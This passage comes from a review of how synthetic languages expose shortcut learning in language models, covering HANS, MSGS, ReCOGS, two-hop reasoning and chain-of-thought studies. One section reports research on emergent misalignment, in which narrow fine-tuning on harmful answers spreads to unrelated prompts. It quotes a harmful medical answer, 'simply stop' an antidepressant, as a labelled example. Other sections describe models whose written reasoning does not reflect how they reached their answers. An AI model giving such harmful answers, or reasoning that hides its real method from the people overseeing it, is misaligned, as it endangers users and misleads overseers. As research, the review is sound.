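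To test whether predicting further ahead helped only by blocking the look-up, Huang and colleagues replaced the stars with trees that branch at every place, where knowing the previous place is never enough to determine the next. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, which supports the view that the look-up had been part of the problem. Predicting further ahead still did better in most cases, so it must also help in some other way. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, predicting further ahead leads the model to find the goal first and work backwards.

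*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested several training objectives that add predictions of later tokens and found that they made next-token prediction significantly worse.

### Shortcuts in models that write out their steps

Current language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, a process called chain-of-thought reasoning. This breaks a hard problem into easier ones, but the extra text can contain new cues.

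Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested this with small transformers and a language of nested calculations. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step, a model writes that double(2) is 4, that the square of 4 ends in 6, and that the answer is 7. One kind of model took everything written so far as input. The other kind, which they call recursive, did each inner calculation in a separate text and passed back only the result.

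The researchers planted a cue in the written steps, and during training it always agreed with the answer. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation equaled the final answer. In another, the answer depended on whether its token came at an even or odd position. The test kept the same kind of calculation but broke the connection between the cue and the answer.

Across six versions, the models that saw all the steps got 99.7–100% of ordinary test problems right, but 0.3–14.7% of problems where the cue no longer worked. On those problems, 70–99% of their answers were the ones the cue predicted. In the version with the copied value, 7.0% of the answers were correct and 92.7% were copies. The recursive models, which couldn't see the cue, got 86–99.7% of the same problems right.

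Writing out correct steps didn't stop these models from taking the answer from the cue. But the cue was right in every training example, so the experiment shows only which rule they learn when the cue and the calculation fit equally well. Separating the calculations protects only against cues outside the current calculation, and someone has to decide in advance how to divide the problem.

The models that saw all the steps also did badly when there was no planted cue but the calculations were longer than in training. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, they got 24.5% right, while the recursive models got 99.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute both failures to training's tendency to find the simplest rule that fits. The more text a model can see, the more likely some simple rule fits by coincidence.

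A model may also write a step and then ignore it. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on problems such as a × b − c, with the product written out as an intermediate step. They put random errors in some of the problems and some of the written steps. When errors in the steps were rare, the models computed the answer from the step, and replacing the step with a different number changed the answer. Above a certain error rate, the models computed the answer directly from the problem, and changing the step made little difference. Both methods follow the rules of arithmetic, so ignoring the step isn't a shortcut in itself, but a researcher can't tell from correct written steps how the model reached its answer.

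Steps that a model doesn't write down may offer even less protection. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) examines COCONUT, a method that gradually replaces written steps with internal states that nobody can read. The researchers added cues to the texts of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Models trained with the cues answered almost all questions correctly when the cue pointed to the correct answer, 13% when there was no cue, and almost none when it pointed to a wrong one. Models trained without cues stayed slightly above 60% whether or not the test had cues. Errors caused by the cue rose sharply when the internal states began to replace written steps. By then the models had also trained on the cues for longer, which may account for some of the rise.

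Rewarding only the final answer doesn't always produce shortcuts. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), transformers had to follow a chain of links and were rewarded only for reaching the right end. They learned to follow it one link at a time, although much less efficient methods would also have earned the reward. The training data included simple cases, which the paper's theory calls for. When tested on more complex problems than any in training, the models solved every one by the same method.

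## Testing a finished language for remaining shortcuts

A researcher can balance only the cues they have thought of, so a finished language still needs testing. The easiest tests don't involve a language model and should come first, because they often reveal a mistake in the generator. The researcher then trains models and tests them on texts sampled differently from the training texts, on names and wordings withheld from training, and on texts where a suspected cue points to the wrong answer.

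### Classifiers that see only part of the text

A partial-input classifier is trained to predict the answer from information that shouldn't be sufficient. In the three-place language, one classifier might get only the question, another only the statements, and a third only word counts or the length of the text. If any of them does better than chance on new texts, the language contains a cue.

The method became widely known in 2018 through natural language inference, where the first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. For the SNLI dataset, people read a caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each answer (follows, contradicts or neither). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI,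 where always giving the most common answer gets 34.3%. On MNLI it got 52–54%, where always giving the most common answer gets about 35%.

The writers' habits had revealed the answers. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. For a hypothesis that followed from the caption, they used more general words, such as "animal" for a dog. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long, and about half of all hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common answer on six. On one of them, its classifier scored 86.6%, six points above the best published result for systems given both sentences.

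Even simpler rules are worth trying, such as always giving the same answer or always picking the last item. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks for identifying the step that made a software agent fail. In some, few failures have a true turning point, so the label usually marks the moment the agent gave up. A rule that picks the final step every time is then nearly always correct.

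*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes using cross-validation to check the test set itself. The researcher divides it into several parts, trains a partial-input classifier on all but one, and uses the classifier to predict the answers in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score for how predictable its answer is. Paired texts with opposite answers must stay in the same part here too. Otherwise a classifier that has memorized one text will get its partner wrong, and the low score could hide a real cue.

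*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful classifier shows that a cue exists, but not that a language model uses it. With natural text, the classifier's success may not even show that the dataset is flawed. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models can sometimes legitimately work out an answer from the choices alone. Invented names give models much less opportunity to do this.

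#### What a failed classifier leaves open

An unsuccessful classifier proves even less. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis in SNLI, so that the two together gave the answer:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
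| Premise has C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| Premise has E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Every row and column contains each answer once, so neither code word alone helps a model predict the answer, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding the sentences.

Feng and colleagues also found such combinations in the original SNLI. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the problems it had missed. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise's last noun, "camera", it correctly answered "contradicts". In similar training examples, the child in the premise was smiling at a camera.

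The three-place language has the same weakness. On the paired texts, classifiers given only the question, only the statements or only word counts all score 50%, but a model can still answer every question by checking the two endpoints for links. To detect this shortcut, the researcher should also train a simple classifier on features of the map, such as the number of links at each endpoint. The generator has the map, so it can compute these features exactly.

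### A second sampler and withheld material

If the classifiers find nothing, the next step is to train the model and test it on new texts from the same generator. A model that fails this test has not learned the training task, so its failures on harder tests would be weak evidence about shortcuts.

The first shifted test keeps the hidden rule but draws the situations differently, as the two samplers of SimpleLogic did. It can expose a cue that nobody has identified, but only if the cue's relation to the answer changes between the samplers. No second way of drawing three-place maps would expose the endpoint check, for example, because the check works equally well on all of them. A drop in accuracy can also mean that the new texts are harder, so the researcher should train another model on the second sampler to see what score is possible.

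The researcher then tests the model on withheld names, withheld wordings and withheld combinations, and reports each result separately. These tests reveal whether the model has memorized particular names or sentences. They can't detect a cue such as the number of links, which stays the same whatever the places are called. If accuracy drops on new names, control tests for unfamiliar words can show whether the names alone cause the drop.

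Tests should also place facts at positions where they never occurred in training. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes theoretical work by Kawata and colleagues in which a transformer learns to find information by its content when the training data are varied and by its position when they are uniform, with a sharp switch between the two.

### Examples in which the cue and the rule disagree

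Once the researcher suspects a particular cue, the most direct test uses texts where it gives the wrong answer. The best-known test set of this kind is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MNLI used three shortcuts, each of which leads to the answer "follows":

| The model answers "follows" if the hypothesis is… | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
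|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

Training on MNLI encourages models to learn these shortcuts. The word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 training examples and the wrong answer for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could use the negation as a cue instead.

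McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the examples. To avoid adding new cues, they chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or the object, since "The book read the student" would be easy to reject without looking at the premise. They also used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction the test needs.

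All four models tested on HANS, including BERT, were almost perfect when the shortcuts gave the right answer. When the shortcuts gave the wrong one, accuracy was under 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. A score far below chance is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score near chance, which could mean only that the examples are hard. BERT got 0% on swapped subjects and objects, as in the first row of the table. Ordinary people got 76% correct on HANS, which they found harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise.

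McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size. The retrained models did very well on HANS, although one that had no information about word order still failed on some types of example. The earlier failures therefore came largely from the original training data. But when the researchers left some types out of the added examples, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow. The added data still contained many passives whose hypothesis didn't follow, so BERT had probably learned to treat the passive itself as a cue, which is why examples added to remove one shortcut also need to be balanced.

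A synthetic language makes a still more precise test possible because the researcher can change only the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this by moving a cue within a text without changing the true answer. If the suspected cue in the three-place language is the number of links, the researcher can add a link from B to A. That link cannot help a traveler get from A to B, so if a model switches from "no" to "yes", the added link caused the error. Accuracy on the edited texts also matters, because a model may depend on a cue without always giving the answer associated with it.

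### Training data that fit two rules

HANS tests for a shortcut that the training data already favored. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked in *Learning Which Features Matter* which rule a model prefers when the data support two equally well. Their dataset, MSGS, pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, such as length or capitalization, making 20 tasks. In one task, every training sentence with the answer 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains "the", while sentences with the answer 0 have neither. The test sentences have one feature but not the other, so the model's answers show which it adopted. They also come from different templates, so remembering the training templates doesn't help.

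The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the answers the linguistic rule gives. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. When the test items and the model's answers are both split evenly between the two labels, the score equals twice the accuracy minus one, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5.

A model's preference for one feature over another means little if it can't recognize both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore trained each model on nine control tasks, in each of which only one feature predicted the answer. They discarded a model's results for any feature where the correlation between its answers and the correct ones was below 0.7.

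The researchers pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 1 million to 1 billion words and also used the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. To measure how strongly each model was biased toward the surface features, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences (10, 30 or 100 in a set of 10,000) with ones that fit only the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic rule took over |
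|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already in many tasks at 0% |

Most models passed most of the control tasks, even after little pretraining. They could detect the linguistic features long before they tended to use them over surface features. The public model usually relied on a linguistic feature rather than the word "the", but it used surface features in many other tasks. Its lead may not be due only to the amount of text, because its pretraining data also included news and web pages, and the researchers had used smaller models for the smaller datasets.

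Most models relied more on the linguistic feature than on sentence length, but much more on capitalization than on the linguistic feature. A researcher therefore can't assume that equally accurate surface cues are equally likely to become shortcuts.

Later work found that changing a model's architecture, like training it on more text, can change these preferences. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on a competition to train models on small amounts of text. Most scores on MSGS were negative, but ELC-BERT, a model with a modified architecture, had high positive scores on average, sometimes well above those of Llama 2.

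#### Successors to MSGS

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied how other training data affect which rule a model learns. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb ("does" or "doesn't") always gave the same result as moving the main one. The test contained sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving "does" is correct.

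Every model got 100% on ordinary test sentences, but the models had learned different rules for forming questions. Which rule they learned depended on a second task, in which they copied statements. When all of these statements had a clause inside the subject, like "who doesn't sing", most models learned to move the main verb. Without such statements, none of the 50 runs learned this rule, and a 1% share was too small to teach it. The copied statements never showed how to form a question, so checking only the question examples would have missed their effect.

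The variety of the copied sentences also mattered. With fewer than 5 sentence structures, the models memorized them. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the shifted test fluctuated during training. With at least 50, the models reliably settled on a rule.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether such a preference carries over to another language. They first trained small models on text with or without sentences that distinguish the two rules for matching a verb to its subject, then trained the same models on English text without such sentences. When the first language was also English, the distinguishing sentences raised accuracy on a synthetic English test from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The gain was 1.7 points when the first language was German and 0.5 when it was Japanese.

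When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the two phases separate sets of tokens, the gain from English to English fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. They used only three runs per condition and kept most of the model fixed in the second phase, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Still, evidence against a shortcut in one vocabulary may have little effect on how a model handles texts in another. If a language has several vocabularies, each needs its own examples that distinguish the rule from the cue.

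### Failures caused by notation

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. COGS counts a logical formula as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) changed the notation without changing what the formulas mean, and trained networks from scratch on the result.

In COGS, the formula for "A cat rolled Lina" includes "cat ( x _ 1 )", where 1 is the position of "cat" in the sentence, counting from zero. Wu and colleagues removed the "x" and the underscore, which add no information. A transformer's accuracy then rose from 62.4% to 81.1% when the object was a name it had seen only in isolation, and from 74.4% to 91.9% when the object was a name it had seen only as a subject. In the original training formulas, a comma came before "x" 44,846 times but before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times, so the model had probably learned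 to write "x" where a name belonged. A recurrent network didn't improve on these two tests, so the effect depends on the architecture.

The position numbers caused a further problem, because more deeply nested sentences are longer and their formulas contain numbers that the model never saw in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the words. The new examples were no more deeply nested, but accuracy on nested sentences rose above the best published results. The earlier failures were therefore due largely to length and numbering.

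Wu and colleagues also tested subjects containing phrases such as "on the plate"; COGS withholds such subjects from training. Both kinds of network scored 0%. Moving some objects to the front of their training sentences, so that these phrases also occurred with low position numbers, raised the transformer's score to 18.6%. Adding subjects such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" raised it as high as 82.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute the original failure mostly to the numbering, but the second change also taught the model that subjects can contain longer phrases, so only the first gain is good evidence about notation.

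The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any consistent renumbering and any order of the formula's parts. On phrases in subjects, the recurrent network scored 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. Both networks did significantly better overall when the researchers restored the position numbers, so the old notation had made some parts of the task harder and others easier.

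A new notation must also keep the meaning of each sentence. Other researchers removed the variables from COGS and reported much higher scores. But their formula for "A zebra needs to walk" mentions a zebra twice without linking the two mentions, so it could also mean that one zebra needs another to walk. Some of the improvement therefore came from leaving out a difficult part of the problem.

A yes/no answer avoids most of these difficulties. If the answer is longer, the researcher should accept every equivalent form and include questions that need the same notation but not the hidden rule. Without these questions, a wrong answer could mean either that the model lacks the rule or only that it has trouble producing the required form, a limitation *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* notes in its own tests.

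### Looking inside the model

When two methods give the same answers on every test a researcher has thought of, inspecting the model's internal state can sometimes tell them apart. The researcher has to change that state and see whether the answer changes as it would if the model used the proposed method, because a model can contain relevant information without using it. The RoBERTa models could recognize linguistic features that they then ignored, and BERT probably had information about subjects and objects when it scored 0% on swapping them. In the algebra experiments, targeted data sets showed which methods the model could use, and changing its internal state helped identify how it carried them out.

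*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) combines these kinds of evidence. In text, words such as "these" and "are" reveal whether a noun is plural, so text alone can't show whether a model has learned more than which words go together. Studdiford and Misra used models that also accept images and let only the picture reveal whether the noun was singular or plural. The models could still use this information to some extent, and their internal mechanisms processed it much like the cues in text.

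### Why one training run is not enough

Random choices in training can determine whether a model learns the shortcut. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. All runs began with the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of a small output layer. Accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

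*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts later work which found that runs that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples lie in one region of low training loss, and runs that relied on overlap lie in another. An average over all runs may therefore not match any single run. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, runs whose accuracy had stabilized ended at either 100% or 0% on the shifted test. The accuracy of other runs kept fluctuating, so their scores also depended on when training stopped.

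If each run has a 20% chance of learning a shortcut, the chance that none of them learns it is 33% with five runs, 11% with ten and 1% with twenty. Even if none of ten runs learns the shortcut, a true rate of up to 26% is still compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

### A checklist for reviewers

The thresholds below assume yes/no questions with equally common answers. Qin and colleagues used the limits of 95% and 5% for cue-conflict texts to decide whether a run had settled on a rule, and the correlation of 0.7 comes from MSGS. The others are rules of thumb. With 10,000 independent test texts, guessing gives an accuracy between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time.

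| Check | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|
| Partial-input classifiers, fixed answers and simple counts, on 10,000 new texts | At most 51% each |
| Ordinary test | At least 95% |
| Control questions with the same names and notation but without the hidden rule | At least 95%, and never a correlation below 0.7 |
| Second sampler | Within 5 points of a model trained on that sampler |
| Withheld names, wordings and combinations, each reported separately | Within 5 points of the ordinary test |
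| Texts where a suspected cue and the rule disagree, one set per cue | At least 95% supports the rule, and at most 5% indicates the shortcut |
| Equivalent notations, if the answer is longer than one word | Scores within 5 points of each other |
| Training runs | At least 10, with every score reported at several late points in training |

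## Whether effects found in synthetic languages reappear in natural-language models

Even if a synthetic language passes every test for shortcuts, results from it may tell us little about the models people use, because a small network trained on invented text differs from those models in size, training method and training data. Researchers therefore have to check separately how far a finding from a synthetic language also holds for natural-language models. Some findings have reappeared almost unchanged, others turned out to depend on the artificial setup, and researchers still disagree about several.

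### The same pattern in two kinds of text

Fine-tuning a well-behaved model on harmful answers to one narrow kind of question often makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used matching experiments in natural and synthetic text to study where the harmful behavior spreads.

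Their natural dataset crosses three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), which makes 12 cells. Every prompt has a good answer and a harmful one. In one medical advice prompt, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks whether it is okay to stop. The good answer is to talk to the doctor who prescribed it, and the harmful one is to simply stop. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 4,100 harmful answers from one cell, then tested them on all 12. They counted an answer as misaligned if an automatic judge rated it harmful but coherent.

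Misalignment generally spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic in all three model families tested. There were exceptions, including a related experiment in which a model that had learned from a teacher model misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of medical advice prompts but only 45.2% of finance tutoring prompts. Askin and colleagues had noticed that misalignment transfers strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both can tell the user directly what to do.

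#### The synthetic version

The basic unit of the synthetic language is a hidden step, which stands in for a single idea, such as a symptom in a medical question. Each step has its own small grammar that produces strings of two to five tokens. The model sees a newly drawn string each time a step occurs, but never sees which step produced it. A topic is a set of 16 steps and a map of which steps can follow which. To write a prompt, the generator follows this map for three to six steps, uses each step's grammar to generate a string, and puts a task label in front.

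The task determines which of these steps make up the answer. The generator draws new strings for them, so the model can't rely on copying tokens from the prompt. Each task has two answer variants. In one task, variant 1 is the last step in the prompt and variant 2 is the first. Askin and colleagues call variant 1 aligned and variant 2 misaligned, although neither is better.

They trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch on both variants, then fine-tuned it on variant 1 in every cell to stand in for safety training. They then trained it for ten steps on variant 2 in a single cell. The table shows how much more often the model gave variant 2 after those ten steps, in a language with five topics and six tasks.

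| Task (variant 1 / variant 2) | Rise in variant 2 answers, in percentage points, across the five topics |
|---|---|
| First step that occurs once / first step that repeats (the task used for misalignment) | 84–93 |
| Most frequent step / least frequent step | 59–78 |
| Last step / first step | 28–39 |
| First and last steps / middle step, and a similar three-step task | 11–21 |
| Step that fills over half the prompt / a different step | About 0 |

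Changing the topic made little difference, even when the new topic's map had almost nothing in common with the training topic's. But these six tasks depend only on the positions and counts of steps, so the same rule works for any topic and a change can easily spread across topics. A second language is a better test because some of its tasks depend on which steps occur. In these tasks, the answer is the first step from a certain half of the 64 steps. The researchers varied how much these halves overlapped between tasks and how similar the topics were. Misalignment again weakened more when the task changed than when the topic did.

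The effect has the same direction in both experiments, but one can't compare its size across them because no common scale measures both the distance between medicine and sports and the distance between two sets of 16 steps.

As Askin and colleagues point out, the synthetic language also leaves out harmful content. Its misaligned answers to different tasks have no harmful meaning in common, so it can't explain why a model trained on insecure code would endorse extremist politics. Other researchers have linked that effect to something like a general persona inside the model.

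The synthetic version adds control over pretraining. When the researchers raised the share of variant 2 in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%, misalignment on the hardest task spread to 15% of answers in other cells, up from 7%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. Nobody knows whether this holds for natural text, because checking would require pretraining several large models.

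### Two invented facts that models could not combine

To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to combine two facts. Natural-language models can often state both facts but answer incorrectly unless they write out the intermediate step. When they answer correctly, they may have memorized the combined answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used invented facts to rule out memorization.

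The researchers made 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the individual facts, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained a question combining both facts, answered both with and without the intermediate step. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains.

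The models recalled the individual facts and did well on questions that combined them when they could write out the intermediate step. When they couldn't, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models where this could be measured, the loss on the right answer was about the same as on an answer taken at random from another question, so the models hadn't made even partial progress. Forcing a model to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second facts didn't help, and neither did extra training that encouraged it to represent the name linking the two facts internally.

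Language models can sometimes combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate step, although the experiment with two invented facts alone would suggest otherwise. In a follow-up experiment, Balesni and colleagues replaced the second invented fact with a real one. For instance, they taught Llama 3 that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. The model had learned the creator of Scala in pretraining. Across 17 datasets of this kind, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out the step. It can't have memorized these answers, because the people are fictional. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it combined at most about a third of the pairs it recalled.

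It also had some success with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

#### Why the natural fact may help

Experiments on small networks suggest an explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on abstract facts and some two-step questions. The model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already been the second step of a training question, but it failed, however long it trained, if that fact had appeared in training only on its own.

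The researchers examined the model's internals and found that its lower layers retrieved the answer to a single-fact question and its upper layers only passed that answer on. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact from an internal representation of the first answer, which training on isolated facts never requires. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share parameters, so that the model could use the same lookup twice, it answered all the new questions correctly.

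In the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, the second facts in the 243 test chains never occurred as second steps in training, so the chains met the condition for failure. A real fact, such as who created Scala, may have appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including indirect references. This would explain why the real fact helped, although nobody has tested this explanation on those models.

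A model can't have memorized invented facts before the experiment, but these facts also lack the varied contexts in which real facts appear during pretraining. A model that fails on them might therefore still succeed with knowledge from pretraining. Researchers can restore some of that variety by including each second fact, such as a friend's birthday, in training questions about other people, then testing new combinations. Adding more facts of the same kind doesn't seem to be enough. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), which uses 100,000 individuals, models could name a held-out person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but they almost never answered the question that combined the two.

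The training objective also matters. Many controlled experiments train a model only on the answer, whereas language models train on every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed three networks that pass the name linking two facts directly to a second round of processing. When trained only on answers, two of the three answered almost all new two-step questions correctly. When they were trained on every token, their accuracy rose and then fell, although the models still recalled both facts. Success with answer-only training may therefore not carry over to training on every token.

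Invented names don't by themselves stop models from combining facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested large DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the models combined up to three facts with at least 94% accuracy. When they had to recall real facts from memory, they answered only 37–64% of two-step questions correctly, although they knew every fact. On synthetic graphs, the same models could name a place two links from the start only 9–40% of the time. Two artificial tests of what looks like the same ability can therefore give very different results.

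### Is step-by-step reasoning a mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic language in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to argue that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. Their language consists of strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

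Models trained from scratch solved every new problem that used a familiar pair of operations. When the training data contained three of the four possible pairs, the models got only 0.01% of final answers right on problems with the fourth pair, although all their written steps were correct. When the models trained on the operations in one order and had to apply them in the other, their answers were right because both orders give the same result, but all their written steps were wrong.

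Similar failures appeared in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Larger models did better on problems close to the training data but not on unfamiliar ones. Two natural-language models were then fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

| Test problems | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs of operations | 100% | 100% |
| A new pair of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
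| Pairs that include an operation missing from training | 0% | 0% |
| One operation, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |
| Familiar pairs with 5% noise in the prompt | 32% | 10% |

Some of these tests are unfair in the sense used for COGS, because nothing in the training data shows what a missing operation does. The test with a new pair of operations is fair, but three pairs provide little evidence that operations are interchangeable, just as three example verbs were too few for SCAN's "jump" test. Zhao and colleagues found that including the missing operations in about 0.015% of examples was enough for a model to learn them quickly, and that models handled new string lengths better after training on varied lengths.

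The paper also offers a mathematical argument. If B is the largest possible error on a problem and n the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

where Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). This is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't predict that a model will fail. In the test with a new pair, there is no overlap and Δ is 1. The limit is then at least 2B, twice the largest error possible, and says nothing about how well the model will do.

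#### Goedecke's objections and later reasoning models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that these problems involve computation, not reasoning. He says a reasoning model considers several approaches and changes direction, often after writing a word like "wait", while a model that applies two fixed operations has nothing to reconsider. He also argues that reasoning needs human language, that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small, and that the paper doesn't compare models with people, who also do badly outside their field.

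The larger models in the revised paper weaken the objection about size, but not the one about changing direction, because the researchers trained all their models on correct solutions with a fixed form. Reasoning models also train by trying problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. With such rewards, the small transformers in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* learned to solve more complex problems than any in their training data. This kind of generalization therefore doesn't require human language, contrary to Goedecke's first argument, and Zhao and colleagues' results don't apply to every training method.

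Reasoning models have since done well on problems in unfamiliar notation, such as the planning tasks in which Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. The most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may have trained on many similar puzzles, but nobody outside Google can measure how far the tasks were from its training data, which Google hasn't published. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem with proprietary models. Their experiments show that narrow training on worked solutions can produce correct-looking steps and wrong answers, but they aren't good evidence that the reasoning of current models is a mirage.

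### Arithmetic about schools and backpacks

In 2024, Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu trained a modified GPT-2 from scratch on computer-generated word problems to study how a transformer solves them. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) reproduces some of these problems and argues that they reveal almost nothing about how large language models do mathematics.

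A typical sentence is "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17." Other sentences define further quantities as sums, differences or multiples of earlier ones, and the question asks for one of them. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 is kept), so 17 + 13 = 7. The trained model got 99% of new problems right. After training on problems with up to 15 operations, it also solved problems with 21. It almost always wrote the shortest solution, leaving out unnecessary quantities. Ye and colleagues concluded from its internal state that it had determined which quantities were necessary before writing the first step.

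Davis's main complaints about the data are that the sentences are nonsense, nearly all of them follow one pattern, and the arithmetic has no connection to real quantities, since 7 children with 20 cookies each would have 2 cookies in total. Ye and colleagues had called the dataset highly diverse because its problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution templates. Davis replies that this is small for so many operations, and it works out to only four or five choices per operation. Real word problems also require common sense. For example, the reader has to know that a farmer who sells milk has less of it afterwards.

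Ye and colleagues deliberately left out common sense because familiar situations would let a model guess which numbers to combine. Davis anticipates this reply and asks why, in that case, they didn't use plain equations. He also suggests choosing small, plausible quantities first and writing sentences that agree with them, as the Label-Priority generator for SimpleLogic does with its facts and rules. That would make the problems more natural, but a model could then rule out implausible answers without doing the arithmetic.

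Davis accepts that the model learned to write the shortest solutions, and he thinks this implies it had identified the necessary quantities in advance. He also allows that a large language model might be able to do whatever this small transformer can. This seems right. The study then supports the conclusion that next-token training can teach a transformer to plan a calculation before writing it down, which is narrower than its title suggests. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether GPT-4 or its successors do the same with ordinary word problems.

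#### A prediction that held at a larger scale

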